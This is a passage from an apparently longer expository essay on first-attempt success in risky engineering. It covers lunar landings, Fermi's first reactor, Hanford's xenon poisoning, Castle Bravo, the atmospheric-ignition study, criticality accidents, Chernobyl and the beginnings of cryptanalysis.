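Landing on the Moon is still difficult, even though celestial mechanics, computers and maps of lunar gravity are far better than they were in the 1960s. Ten lunar landing missions succeeded or failed between April 2023 and June 2025. Three landed upright: India's Chandrayaan-3, China's Chang'e 6 and Blue Ghost, from the American company Firefly. Three others reached the surface and sent back data but ended up on their sides or upside down. Three crashed. The tenth, Astrobotic's Peregrine, leaked propellant soon after launch and never reached the Moon.

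Four of the seven troubled missions had difficulty measuring their height above the ground. The first was Hakuto-R, from the Japanese company ispace. The Planetary Society's *Every Mission to the Moon, Ever* lists it as having crashed in April 2023. As the craft flew over the rim of a crater, its altimeter correctly showed its height suddenly increase by about 3 km. The software treated this as a fault and ignored the altimeter from then on. The craft slowed almost to a stop about 5 km up, where the computer calculated its height as zero, and fell when its fuel ran out.

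In February 2024, Odysseus, from the American company Intuitive Machines, reached the Moon with its laser rangefinders disabled because nobody had released a safety switch before launch. It landed and tipped over. The company's second lander, Athena, had noisy altimeter readings and also ended up on its side. Ispace's second lander, Resilience, crashed in June 2025 because its rangefinder provided usable readings too late for the lander to slow down.

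The other three troubled missions had mechanical or control failures. A valve failed on Peregrine. Russia's Luna 25 crashed in August 2023 after an orbit-changing engine burn lasted 127 seconds instead of 84. Japan's SLIM lost the nozzle of one of its two main engines just above the surface and landed nose down, but only about 55 metres from its target.

A crewed mission must also bring its crew home. In April 2026, Artemis II took four astronauts around the Moon and back, the first crew to make the trip since 1972. Artemis I had sent the same kind of capsule there without a crew in 2022. That capsule returned safely, but its heat shield had lost chunks of charred material, which engineers had not predicted. Before NASA put astronauts on board, engineers traced the damage to gas trapped inside the shield and changed the path through the atmosphere for Artemis II.

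### What the theory guaranteed

The Soviet Union and the United States used the same equations of celestial mechanics, so the theory cannot explain why their records in landing on the Moon differed. The Soviet Union needed twelve attempts to land a working craft. The United States landed Surveyor 1 in June 1966, on the Surveyor programme's first attempt, 14 km from its target.

Surveyor 1 also came after a good deal of practice. NASA had used three dummy Surveyors to test the rocket. The first rocket exploded on the launch pad. The second put its dummy on a path so accurate that it would have needed no correction to hit the Moon if the Moon had been there. On the third flight, the upper stage failed to restart properly. Meanwhile, the Rangers had photographed the Moon from close up, and Luna 9 had shown that a lander would not sink into the dust.

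Theory guaranteed that controllers could bring a craft close to another planet on the first attempt if it left Earth at roughly the right speed, stayed in working order and carried out its commands. In the early years, craft rarely met all these conditions. Of the 57 launched towards the Moon, Venus and Mars by the end of 1965, fewer than one in five succeeded. If the United States or the Soviet Union had been allowed only one launch, it would very probably have failed, even though its celestial mechanics were entirely correct.

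## Nuclear criticality: calculating a threshold before reaching it

People can stack uranium for weeks with no visible effect, until one more layer lets a nuclear chain reaction sustain itself. On 2 December 1942, the physicist Enrico Fermi and his team at the University of Chicago became the first to cross this threshold, and they knew beforehand almost exactly where it was.

### What makes a chain reaction grow

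When a neutron strikes a uranium-235 nucleus, the nucleus can split into two fragments. This process, called fission, releases millions of times more energy than a chemical reaction. It also releases two or three new neutrons (Reed, 2020, *Piles of piles*). Each of these may split another nucleus, be absorbed without causing fission, or escape from the material.

The *multiplication factor*, k, is the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. If a fission releases 2.5 neutrons on average and 40% of them cause another fission, k is 1 and the reaction sustains itself, a state called *criticality*. Small differences in k matter because they compound. After a thousand generations, one fission has become about 21,000 if k is 1.01, while at 0.99 the chain has almost certainly died out.

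People can tell that an assembly is nearing criticality before it gets there. A few uranium nuclei split spontaneously, and each starts a short chain of fissions. Each fission causes k more on average, so while k is below 1, a chain averages 1 + k + k² + … = 1/(1 − k) fissions. That makes 2 fissions when k is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. The reading on a neutron counter therefore rises as the assembly approaches criticality, where k equals 1.

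Whether an assembly is critical depends partly on its size. Neutrons originate throughout the material but escape only through its surface, so a larger piece loses a smaller share of them. The *critical mass* is the mass at which k reaches 1. It is smallest for a sphere, which has less surface than any other shape of the same volume. In the simplest model of leakage, a cube needs 24% more material than a sphere.

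Suppose a solution of enriched uranium goes critical as a sphere 30 cm across, which holds 14 litres. In the same model, the solution can never go critical in a pipe less than 23 cm wide, however long the pipe is, because too many neutrons escape through the sides. A pipe 20 cm wide could safely hold 100 litres, but just over 16 litres would start a chain reaction in a bucket as deep as it is wide.

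Ordinary tidiness can cause this. Schlesser's *Nuclear Criticality Safety* reprints a safety engineer's story about a plant that kept its uranium solution in pipes and vessels of safe shapes. A supervisor found that an employee had put a pail under a leaking joint, and immediately posted a rule that leaks must drip on the floor.

The critical mass also depends on density. At twice the density, a neutron travels half as far between collisions, so the critical sphere is half as wide. It has an eighth of the volume and therefore a quarter of the mass. Surrounding material, such as water or a person's hands, lowers the critical mass by reflecting some of the escaping neutrons back.

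The last factor is the speed of the neutrons. Natural uranium is only 0.7% uranium-235, and the rest is nearly all uranium-238, which tends to capture fast neutrons without splitting. Fission releases neutrons at about 20 million metres per second. According to Reed, once they have slowed to about 2,000 metres per second, a uranium-235 nucleus is over 200 times as likely to split as a uranium-238 nucleus is to capture them. This more than makes up for the rarity of uranium-235, since 0.7 × 200 is 140, compared with 99.3 for uranium-238.

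A *moderator* slows neutrons down as they bounce off its light nuclei. Graphite and heavy water work with natural uranium. Ordinary water captures too many neutrons for that, but it works well with enriched uranium, so adding water to a harmless quantity of enriched uranium can make it critical.

### Prompt and delayed neutrons

Suppose that k is 1.001 and that a neutron lasts one millisecond before it causes another fission. A thousand generations pass in a second, so the power is multiplied by 1.001 a thousand times, which raises it by a factor of about 2.72. In a minute it would rise by a factor of more than 10²⁶, so nobody could control such a reactor by hand.

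Reactors are controllable because some neutrons are emitted late. Most are *prompt*, emitted almost at the instant of fission, but in uranium-235 about 0.65% are *delayed*, emitted when the fragments decay about 13 seconds later on average. The average time between generations is then roughly 0.001 + 0.0065 × 13, or 0.085 seconds, and the power takes about 85 seconds to grow by a factor of e. A more exact calculation, which treats fragments with different delays separately, gives about a minute.

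This holds only while k − 1 is smaller than the delayed fraction, 0.0065, because the chain reaction then cannot grow until the delayed neutrons appear. Above that, prompt neutrons are enough by themselves, a state physicists call *prompt critical*. At k = 1.01 they alone cause 1.0034 new fissions for each old one, and the power in this example rises about 30-fold every second. In a lump of metal with no moderator, a neutron lasts only about a hundred-millionth of a second, and the same excess multiplies the power by e every three millionths of a second. An operator who raises k from 1.001 to 1.005 still has time to correct a mistake, but may not after raising it to 1.01.

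### Test piles

Fermi's team did not know at first whether natural uranium could sustain a reaction, because impurities in the uranium or graphite might capture too many neutrons. They investigated by building *piles*, which were heaps of uranium and moderator. Reed counts about 90 of these in six countries between 1939 and the end of 1946, roughly 60 of them in the United States. Some contained no uranium and served only to test graphite. Fermi later recalled, in an account carried by the Atomic Heritage Foundation, that the team had built and tested thirty piles too small to sustain a reaction.

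A small pile always leaks too many neutrons to go critical. Fermi therefore devised a way to find what k would be in an infinitely large pile of the same material, from which nothing could leak. The team put a source of neutrons at the base of a column and measured how the number of neutrons fell with height. If fissions replaced more neutrons than the material absorbed, the number would fall more slowly than leakage alone would make it fall. The formula is approximately:

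k = 1 + L²(2π²/a² − 1/b²)

Here a is the column's effective width, b is the height over which the number of neutrons falls by a factor of e, and L is a measure of how far neutrons travel before the material absorbs them. In the team's 27th such pile, a was 257 cm and L² was 666 cm². If fission had exactly balanced absorption, b would have been 57.8 cm. The measured value was 64.5 cm, so k was 1.039.

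*Enrico Fermi and the Physics and Engineering of a nuclear pile* (2008) dates the first value of k above 1 to August 1942, after a delivery of very pure uranium oxide. With uranium metal instead of oxide, k was about 1.07, but the team had only about six tons of suitable metal.

### Building up to the critical layer

That autumn the team built a full-sized pile, Chicago Pile-1, in a squash court under the stands of the university's stadium. They had planned a sphere of about 75 layers of graphite bricks, with lumps of uranium or uranium oxide in every other layer and the best materials near the centre. The finished pile contained about 350 tonnes of graphite and 42 tonnes of uranium metal and oxide. They built it inside a balloon-cloth tent so that, if it fell just short of criticality, they could pump out the air, which captures some neutrons.

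Every night, Fermi's team left a piece of indium foil near the centre of the pile, where neutrons made it radioactive, and measured its activity in the morning. The activity would grow without limit as the pile neared criticality, making it awkward to plot, so they plotted the square of the pile's effective radius divided by the activity. If the material's k were exactly 1, this ratio would stay constant as the pile grew. If k were higher, the ratio would fall, reaching zero at the critical size. Fermi's report *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (1952) describes the method.

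| Layers built | Foil activity (counts per minute) | Radius squared ÷ activity |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 42 | 390 |
| 25 | 148 | 270 |
| 36 | 470 | 149 |
| 45 | 1,360 | 70 |
| 51 | 4,400 | 25 |
| 54 | 12,400 | 9.5 |

A straight line through the last two ratios reaches zero at layer 56, where the pile went critical. Lines through earlier pairs of points reach zero sooner, at layer 47 or 48 for the first pair and layer 53 for the next. A team that relied on these earlier forecasts would have become cautious too early, which is safer than becoming cautious too late.

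The original design overestimated the height needed for criticality. According to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the US government's official account of the bomb project, the pile became critical at three-quarters of the height that the most cautious estimates had called for, because the test piles had given values of k that were too low. Fermi estimated the error at only 0.003 or 0.004. The nightly measurements revealed the discrepancy in time. As a further precaution, the team had inserted strips of cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, well before the pile reached the critical layer. They removed the strips once a day to check progress. Any single strip was enough to keep the finished pile below criticality.

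### 2 December 1942

The team stopped at layer 57. With all the cadmium control rods out, the multiplication factor k would be about 1.0006, less than a tenth of the way from critical to prompt critical.

Fermi's team still approached the threshold in steps, as the U.S. Department of Energy's *CP-1 Goes Critical* recounts. In the morning Fermi had all but one of the control rods removed. George Weil then pulled the last rod out a little at a time. As long as k was below 1, the neutron count rose after each pull and then levelled off. Fermi checked the instruments before ordering the next pull. The count takes longer to level off near the threshold, so they had to wait to be sure whether they had crossed it.

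Shortly after 11:30 an automatic rod dropped into the pile because someone had set its trigger too low, and Fermi called a lunch break. In mid-afternoon Weil pulled the control rod a final time, and the neutron count kept rising. The usual accounts put this at 3:25, although the U.S. Department of Energy's *The First Reactor* (1982) gives 3:36 as the accepted time. The reaction ran for 28 minutes and reached half a watt.

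The team had several ways to stop the reaction. Weil could push the last rod back in. If the neutron count passed a set limit, an electromagnet would release a catch and a falling weight would pull a safety rod into the pile in about two seconds. Norman Hilberry stood on the balcony with an axe, ready to cut the rope that held back another rod. Three more people could flood the pile with a cadmium solution. But the pile had no radiation shield or cooling system, and it was in the middle of a city. The official historians of the Atomic Energy Commission later called the experiment a "gamble".

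The physics made a safe shutdown likely. With all the cadmium out, the power doubled about once a minute, so it would have risen only about 2% while a safety rod fell. Even without delayed neutrons, a reproduction factor 0.0006 above 1 would have multiplied the power by e only about every 1.7 seconds, and the rod could still have stopped the reaction at a few watts. The team could be this relaxed only because they knew how small the excess was.

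### Building the pile without the calculation

A team that followed the same plan with no cadmium, no counters and no idea that a threshold existed would never have finished the sphere. Around layer 57, the reaction would have begun to double every minute, without any visible or audible sign. Had they finished, k would have been close to 1.01, beyond prompt critical, by a rough calculation from Fermi's figures.

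At that rate, the pile's power would rise from half a watt to a megawatt in 21 minutes. On 12 December Fermi's team ran the pile at 200 watts and measured 50 milliroentgens a minute beside it. Radiation rises in proportion to power, so a megawatt would give 250 roentgens a minute, enough to kill someone within a few minutes. Heat would eventually have slowed the reaction, but probably not before the builders had received a fatal dose.

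A competent team would have had counters, though, and would have seen the activity nearly triple between layers 51 and 54. It would probably have stopped to ask why. Fermi's team knew from theory where the threshold was and how fast the power would rise beyond it, but careful people could have found the threshold by measurement alone.

Poor knowledge was more likely to result in a pile that did nothing. German physicists also understood the principle of a chain reaction. But Reed recounts that in January 1941 a wrong measurement led Walther Bothe to conclude that graphite captured too many neutrons, so the German programme gave up on graphite, the easier route, and turned to heavy water, which was hard to obtain. It built some 20 piles and never achieved a self-sustaining reaction. Rivalry between research groups, shortages and bombing also held it back, so the comparison with Chicago is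 rough.

Theory was also less help with the bomb factories, which would handle enriched uranium and plutonium. According to a history by Hugh Paxton, reprinted by Schlesser, designers had to work without criticality guidance because experiments could not begin until enough material existed. The generous design of the plant that processed reactor fuel at Hanford, in Washington State, allowed operators to run it conservatively until they had better data.

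### Xenon at Hanford

Generous design also saved Hanford's B Reactor, which the United States built to make plutonium. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *B Reactor*, its design power was 250,000 kilowatts, 250 times that of its predecessor at Oak Ridge. Soon after the reactor first ran at high power in September 1944, the reaction faded and stopped. It restarted some hours later, then faded again.

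Crawford Greenewalt of DuPont, the company that had built the reactor, plotted the decline and recognised the pattern of radioactive decay. According to the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *The Control Room*, the physicist John Wheeler worked out the cause. Fission produces radioactive iodine, which decays over several hours into xenon-135. The xenon captures neutrons extremely readily, and it builds up until k falls below 1. Once the reaction stops, the xenon decays too, and k recovers.

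The designers had calculated the neutron balance without this xenon. Small piles could not have revealed the problem, because the amount of xenon depends on the rate of fission and Chicago Pile-1 had run at no more than about 200 watts. Although its results were a good guide to whether a large pile would go critical, they were poor evidence of whether it would stay critical at a million times the power.

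The original design called for 1,500 tubes of uranium fuel. *The Manhattan Project* recounts that DuPont had insisted on building in more, over the objections of scientists who thought the company too cautious. Hanford's official history page, *Projects & Facilities*, reports that crews filled another 504 tubes, increasing the total by a third, and that the extra fuel made up for the neutrons lost to xenon. The reactor discharged its first irradiated fuel on Christmas Day.

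This error was easy to recover from because it made the reactor stop. The operators lost time, but they could study the stopped reactor and try again. Although DuPont's engineers had not foreseen xenon, they had included spare tubes in case the calculation was wrong. Extra fuel in those tubes would have helped against almost any unexpected loss of neutrons, but not if the designers had overlooked something that added neutrons.

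### Castle Bravo

The designers of Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb the United States tested at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific on 1 March 1954, made that sort of mistake. According to Nielsen's *Which Future?* (2026), they expected an explosion of 6 megatons, equivalent to 6 million tons of TNT, and got 15.

The bomb's fuel was a compound of lithium and deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. When a neutron strikes lithium-6, it produces tritium, an even heavier form, which fuses with deuterium and releases a great deal of energy. According to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*, only 40% of the lithium was lithium-6. The rest was lithium-7, which the designers had assumed would contribute almost nothing. But the fast neutrons in the explosion made tritium from lithium-7 as well.

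The calculation therefore used the right physics for the reactions it included, but it left one out. A laboratory measurement of what fast neutrons do to lithium-7 would have been safe and might have exposed the mistake. Nobody could intervene once the bomb went off, because the reaction ended in far less time than a safety rod takes to fall.

The fuel in the bomb limited the size of the explosion, so the test programme and the rest of the world survived the error. But Nielsen writes that fallout seriously exposed more than a thousand people downwind to radiation and caused many deaths, though the number is disputed.

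### Whether a bomb would ignite the atmosphere

Physicists on the wartime bomb project also considered a disaster without such a limit. Air is mostly nitrogen, and nitrogen nuclei release energy if they collide hard enough to react. Edward Teller worried that a bomb might heat the air enough to start a reaction that would spread through the atmosphere, as Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* recounts. Hans Bethe, who led the project's theoretical division, examined the problem with others. By the first nuclear test in July 1945, physicists had ruled out such a reaction, according to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*.

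Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out a detailed calculation in a Los Alamos report the following year. For the fire to spread, each newly heated region of air has to produce energy faster than it loses it. The main loss is radiation from hot electrons, and air is so transparent to this radiation that most of the energy escapes. The three physicists compared gain and loss at each temperature and found that the loss was always greater.

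"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" deliberately overestimates the danger. It assumes that nitrogen nuclei react whenever they come into contact, and that every reaction releases as much energy as the most energetic one thought important. Under these assumptions, the margin of safety shrinks as the temperature rises. At about 100 billion degrees, the air would lose only about twice as much energy as it gained.

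No bomb they could foresee would heat enough air to that temperature. They considered a sphere of air 57 metres in radius, because in a small volume the particles that carry the energy would escape before heating the air around them. By their figures, the nuclei in that sphere would need more energy than the complete fission of 1,000 tonnes of uranium releases, and at most about 1% of a bomb's energy would heat them. In a larger fireball, radiation would also carry off extra energy, which it would gain by colliding with hot electrons before it escaped.

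Nielsen remarks that he is glad the physicists got the nitrogen right and the lithium wrong. This was partly luck, but the two calculations also had different purposes. Castle Bravo's designers wanted the most likely yield, so a missing reaction made their answer wrong. Konopinski and his colleagues wanted an upper limit. They had assumed that nitrogen nuclei reacted at every contact, so an undiscovered reaction between them would probably not have changed the conclusion, though a serious mistake about how hot air loses energy could have.

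Experiments could not have settled the question safely. The safety margin shrinks as temperature rises, so harmless small explosions would not have proved that a larger one was harmless, and there could be no second attempt after a failure. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but they thought their argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis, and they called for further work.

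## Criticality accidents after the physics was known

By 1945, physicists could estimate how much uranium or plutonium would sustain a chain reaction, and they had instruments to show when they were getting close. At least 60 criticality accidents, or unintended self-sustaining chain reactions, still occurred between then and 1999, killing 21 people.

Criticality accidents are far weaker than bombs. Heat and gas bubbles make the material expand, which pushes the multiplication factor k back below 1, usually before anything breaks. The danger is radiation at close range. Without treatment, a sudden dose of 400 to 500 rem (a unit of radiation dose) kills about half the people who receive it. In fuel plant accidents, everyone who died had been within about a metre of the reaction, according to the NCSD Education Committee's *Nuclear Criticality Accidents in the Workplace* (2020).

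### Sixty accidents

The fullest account, written by American and Russian specialists, is *A Review of Criticality Accidents 2000 Revision* (McLaughlin, Monahan and colleagues, 2000). It describes 22 accidents in process plants and 38 in experiments or research reactors. Nobody in a process plant, where nuclear material is purified and shaped, intends to start a chain reaction, whereas experimenters often intend to reach criticality or come close to it. The review leaves out large power reactors, so it does not cover Chernobyl.

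| Country | Process accidents | Deaths | Experiment and research reactor accidents | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union and Russia | 13 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| United States | 7 | 2 | 26 | 5 |
| Japan | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| United Kingdom | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Canada | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Argentina, Belgium, France and Yugoslavia | 0 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 22 | 9 | 38 | 12 |

Of the 22 process accidents, 21 involved solutions or slurries, and one involved metal ingots. None happened in storage or transport. Liquids slow neutrons, which lowers the critical mass. They also leak, separate into layers and take the shape of whatever holds them.

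Fifteen of the 22 process accidents happened between April 1957 and December 1965. Plants had begun to handle much more material, and McLaughlin and colleagues think attention to criticality had not kept up.

### Slotin's demonstration, 1946

On 21 May 1946, Louis Slotin was showing colleagues at Los Alamos how to bring a plutonium core close to criticality. The core, a 6.2 kg sphere about 9 cm across, was subcritical on its own, but a beryllium shell around it would reflect escaping neutrons back into it. Slotin had put the core in the lower half of the shell and was lowering the upper half by hand, with his thumb in a hole at the top. One edge rested on the lower half, and he held up the other with the tip of a screwdriver.

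The upper half dropped into place, and people in the room saw a blue flash. Slotin probably separated the halves again within half a second. About 3 × 10¹⁵ nuclei had split, releasing roughly enough heat to boil a mug of water. Slotin received about 2,100 rem and died nine days later. The seven others in the room received between 37 and 360 rem.

Slotin had both the theory and a warning. The same core had killed Harry Daghlian nine months earlier, when a brick slipped from his hand while he was building a reflector around it. *Lessons Learned From Early Accidents at Los Alamos* (Malenfant, 2023) quotes a memo that Raemer Schreiber, who was in the room with Slotin, wrote a week after the accident. Schreiber wrote that Slotin had nominally followed the rules and had provided wedges to catch the shell, but the wedges had failed. According to Patrick Cleary's firsthand account, as retold in the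 Los Alamos Historical Society's *The Slotin Accident*, Slotin was using the screwdriver to remove the spacers. If so, he had deliberately removed the safeguard.

Schreiber doubted that new rules would prevent another accident. He recommended rehearsing without the plutonium, using remote control with a very fast shutdown device, and transferring anyone who had stopped being nervous about the work. Los Alamos moved to remote control, with operators a quarter of a mile from the experiment. Hugh Paxton, who worked there, recalls in a foreword to the review that later accidental bursts did not harm the operators.

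### A stirrer at Los Alamos, 1958

Workers in process plants often stand within arm's length of the material. A plant at Los Alamos recovered plutonium from waste solutions that normally held less than 0.1 g per litre. On 30 December 1958, during an annual inventory, plutonium-rich solids that should have been kept apart ended up in a steel tank one metre wide. Acid then separated the liquid into two layers. The upper layer, 160 litres of organic solvent, held 3.1 kg of plutonium, or about 19 g per litre.

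A thin layer loses many neutrons through its top and bottom. By the review's estimate, this one held about three and a half times as much plutonium as would have gone critical in a sphere at the same concentration. It was 203 mm deep, and the critical depth was 210 mm.

An operator switched on the stirrer and looked in through a sight glass. The blades forced liquid up the wall of the tank and thickened the layer in the middle, which took the tank past criticality in about a second. Within about three seconds the stirring had mixed the two layers, which ended the reaction because the mixture held only 6.8 g per litre, too little to go critical in a tank of any size. The operator received about 12,000 rem and died 36 hours later.

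The laboratory's criticality safety committee had reviewed the plant about a month before the accident. The laboratory already planned to replace the large tanks with pipes 15 cm wide, which would take six to eight months. Written controls had worked for more than seven years, so people thought they would be enough until then. The laboratory installed the new equipment within about six weeks of the accident.

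At Wood River Junction, Rhode Island, in July 1964, an operator mistook a correctly labeled bottle of concentrated uranium solution for one that held almost no uranium. The solution went critical when he emptied it into a tank 46 cm wide, and he died 49 hours later. An hour and a half after the accident, the plant superintendent went in and turned off the tank's stirrer. The swirling liquid settled into a more compact shape and probably went critical again, whereas at Los Alamos starting a stirrer had caused the accident. The superintendent and a supervisor received unexpectedly high doses but survived.

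### Seven batches at Tokaimura, 1999

In September 1999, three workers at a fuel plant in Tokaimura, Japan, were preparing uranium enriched to 18.8% for an experimental reactor. They needed 16.8 kg in solution and dissolved it in seven batches of 2.4 kg, the most the rules allowed per batch. Under the plant's licence, they should have collected the solution in narrow columns, where all 45 litres would have stayed far below criticality.

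The company had already changed the procedure without authorisation, telling workers to dissolve the uranium in steel buckets, which saved about an hour. The workers made a more serious change by pouring the solution into a precipitation tank instead of the columns. The columns' drain tap was only about 10 cm above the floor, which made it hard to fill the shipping bottles. The tank was easier to empty and had a stirrer, but it was also 45 cm wide, and the cooling water around its lower half reflected neutrons back into the solution.

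The workers poured in four batches on 29 September and two more the next morning without incident. At about 10:35 they began the seventh, one pouring from the stairs while another held the funnel. Radiation alarms went off near the end of the pour, when the liquid was about 28 cm deep.

The reaction continued for about 20 hours. The licence stated that a criticality accident was not credible, so the company had not prepared for one, and neutron detectors had to come from neighbouring sites. Teams eventually forced the water out of the cooling jacket, which let more neutrons escape, and then added boric acid to absorb neutrons. The two workers who had been pouring died after 82 and 210 days. About 200 residents left their homes, and none received more than 2.5 rem.

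### Whether the physics was ever at fault

McLaughlin and colleagues found that each of the 22 process accidents had several causes. Equipment failure played a minor part or none, and they attributed none of the accidents to a faulty calculation by a criticality analyst. They also found no new physics. For 21 of the accidents, they calculated how much material would have been critical as a sphere and compared the results with known critical masses. Eighteen agreed well, and reflected neutrons or poor records could explain the other three. *Systematics of Reconstructed Process Facility Criticality Accidents* (1999) had already used simple hand calculations to confirm that the reported conditions were credible.

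This is good evidence that the nuclear physics was right, but weaker evidence that the analysis was, because some plants did hardly any. At Mayak, the Soviet plutonium works, one physicist was handling criticality safety part-time when the first process accident happened in March 1953, and the operators had no training in it. When a vessel of plutonium solution foamed and grew hot, they poured the contents back where they had come from and finished their shift, and one of them later lost both legs.

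The finding about calculations also applies only to process plants. In April 1952, experimenters at Los Alamos assembled a stack of uranium plates that was well past criticality, after two people had independently made a mistake in the arithmetic. The experimenters had broken a rule by not plotting their measurements as they went, and the graph would have shown the danger. They were working by remote control, and nobody was hurt.

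In other cases the calculation was sound, but the plant did not match its assumptions. A fuel factory in Novosibirsk had two flat tanks, designed to be a safe 100 mm thick. According to the design calculations, the pair could not go critical with less than 100 kg of uranium-235, but they went critical in May 1997 with about 17 kg. The walls had bulged to as much as 132 mm apart, and a crust of uranium had built up at the bottom over many years. The factory had also switched from 36% to 90% enriched uranium without consulting the nuclear regulator. The bulging does not fit well with the finding that equipment failure hardly mattered.

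The 1978 criticality accident at a fuel reprocessing plant in Idaho arose from a mistake about chemistry. A leaking water valve slowly diluted a solution used to wash impurities out of a uranium-bearing liquid. The weakened solution began to remove the uranium too, and about 10 kg collected in a column that normally held less than 1 kg. Safety analysts had identified the danger of dilution in 1974 but wrongly assumed that an accident would also require the flow to stop. McLaughlin and colleagues judged that the analysts had concentrated too much on the physics of staying subcritical and too little on what might go wrong.

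Even specialists sometimes misjudged the physics. Mayak relied on calculated critical sizes until a fatal accident in 1957, then set up its own experiments to measure them. On 2 January 1958, three experimenters unbolted a wide, shallow tank of uranium solution and lifted it to pour out what was left. Their bodies reflected neutrons and the liquid changed shape as they moved the tank, and the solution went critical. All three died within a week. The review lists as one cause their failure to realise how much a change of shape can matter in a shallow solution.

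Experts who knew the theory could still make fatal mistakes. At Sarov in 1997, an expert rebuilding an experiment from 1972 copied the outer diameter of a copper reflector as 265 mm instead of 205 mm. While he was putting the parts together by hand, a piece of the reflector fell into place and the assembly went critical. He died within three days.

Criticality theory gives the multiplication factor k for a known arrangement of material. Most of the process accidents happened because people were wrong about the arrangement: how much uranium or plutonium was in a vessel, how concentrated it was, or what shape it would take, so better nuclear calculations would have prevented few of them. Workers at Tokaimura and at Mayak in 1953 needed to understand far less than a physicist, mainly that a quantity harmless in one container may kill them in another.

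### Safe shapes, double contingency and alarms

The surest remedy was to use the theory to design equipment that could not go critical on its own. If a pipe is too narrow to go critical, nobody has to know how much solution is inside. Before their first accident, Soviet plants used mostly wide vessels, which allowed higher production. By 1968 they had replaced more than 95% of them with vessels of safer shapes. But several such vessels can go critical together if they are close enough, and a safe column doesn't prevent an accident if workers pour its contents into a wide tank.

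Designers therefore also follow the *double contingency principle*. They should design a process so that a criticality accident would require at least two unlikely, independent changes in conditions at the same time. If each change has a one in a thousand chance of happening during an operation, both will happen about once in a million operations. But if a single decision can cause both, the risk may be close to one in a thousand again.

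At Tokaimura, the protection from the batch limit depended on the narrow columns. The limit controlled only how much the workers dissolved at once, and they could safely combine batches in the columns. Their decision to use the wide tank instead defeated both safeguards.

Plants also relied on written limits and records. In 1965, an operator at Mayak telephoned the laboratory for the uranium content of batch 1726 and was given the figure for batch 1826. The true content was 44%, about 138 times the figure given. The operator loaded more than seven times the permitted amount into a vessel, and it went critical. McLaughlin and colleagues recommend putting such information in writing.

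Alarms cannot prevent the first burst, but most of the process accidents had more than one, so people who left at once received smaller doses. They also had to stay out. After an accident at Mayak in 1968, a shift supervisor tricked a radiation officer into leaving, went back in and apparently tried to move or empty the vessel. This set off a larger burst, and the supervisor died about a month later.

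The frequency of process accidents fell sharply after the mid-1960s, from about one a year in each of the two main countries to roughly one a decade. McLaughlin and colleagues credit safer vessels, specialist staff, published data and more attention from managers. They don't compare the number of accidents with the amount of material plants handled, so changes in production may explain part of the fall. The last accident in the United States was in Idaho in 1978, and the last reported anywhere was in 1999, according to the NCSD Education Committee. An explosion killed five people at Sarov in December 2026, but Russian officials blamed a propellant charge for conventional ammunition and reported normal radiation levels, according to *Five workers killed in ‘gunpowder accident’ at Russian nuclear facility* (Reynolds, 2026).

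The industry learned much of its safe practice by trial and error, even though it knew the physics from the start. It could do so because most accidents killed one person or nobody and left the equipment usable. The Oak Ridge plant where eight people received significant radiation doses in June 1958 was running again within three days.

### Chernobyl

The reactor that exploded at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986 used graphite to slow its neutrons and water to carry away heat. The water also absorbed neutrons, so k tended to rise when it boiled into steam. At low power this effect could outweigh the effects that normally kept the reactor steady, and a rise in power would then make more steam, which would raise the power further. The designers included this effect in their calculations but underestimated how strong it could become.

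Safety also depended on how much neutron absorption the control rods were providing, which engineers expressed as an equivalent number of fully inserted rods. The rules required at least 15, but during a low-power test on the night of the accident, the figure was about half that. The operators had no gauge that showed it continuously and had to rely on a computer calculation. They also did not know why it mattered so much. Each rod had a length of graphite below its absorbing section, and when a fully withdrawn rod began to move in, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the core and briefly raised k there. With nearly all the rods withdrawn, the emergency shutdown could therefore increase the power before reducing it. Within seconds of the operators pressing the shutdown button, the power surged and destroyed the reactor.

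Engineers had already seen this effect in 1983, while testing a similar reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania. According to INSAG-7, the 1992 reassessment by the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, the design organisation told the other plants about it and said it would limit how far operators could withdraw the rods, but never imposed the limits.

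## Ciphers designed without proofs, and how they were broken

Codebreakers search a cipher for anything its designer overlooked, whereas a uranium solution ends up in a vessel of the wrong shape by accident.

A *cipher* is a method of turning a readable message into one that outsiders cannot read. The *key* is the secret information, usually a number, that the recipient needs to recover the message. An *attacker* is anyone who tries to read, forge or alter messages without permission. For most of history, people trusted a cipher if known attacks failed on it. An *ad hoc cipher* is trusted only for that reason, with no proof that breaking it would also solve a problem assumed to be hard.

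### Kerckhoffs's principle

During the Russo-Turkish War of 1877–78, the French war ministry received an encrypted telegram on a Sunday, when the official in charge of such messages was away. The minister did not know the key, so he asked his son, a staff officer, to try without it. His son deciphered the telegram in a few hours.

Kerckhoffs (1883) told this story in *La cryptographie militaire* to show how weak the army's ciphers were. He was amazed that scholars recommended wartime ciphers that a fairly experienced codebreaker could solve in under an hour.

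Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist, listed six requirements for a military cipher. The second was that the system must not need to be secret, so that it would do no harm if the enemy got hold of it. "The system" meant the tables, code books and machines, not the key. An army has to give this material to many people and may lose a set in any battle, while a key is much easier to replace. The modern version, as Petitcolas (2023) gives it in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, is that security must lie only in the choice of keys, and that designers should treat everything else as public knowledge.

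Kerckhoffs's principle covers what the attacker knows, but not what the attacker can do, such as sending false messages and watching how the recipient reacts.

### Design, attack and repair

In 1979 Adi Shamir, Ronald Rivest and Leonard Adleman described a way for two people to play poker over a communication line without a trusted third party. Their method represented each card as a number and disguised it by raising it to a secret odd power and keeping only the remainder after division by a large prime. The computer scientist Richard Lipton saw that the dealer could cheat by controlling who got the aces, because raising a number to an odd power in this arithmetic does not change whether it is a square.

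Lipton (2010) recalls in *Breaking Provably Secure Systems* that Rivest replied by return mail with a repair. The repair stopped that attack, but the other player could still learn a few bits of information about the dealer's hand, which is enough to win in the long run.

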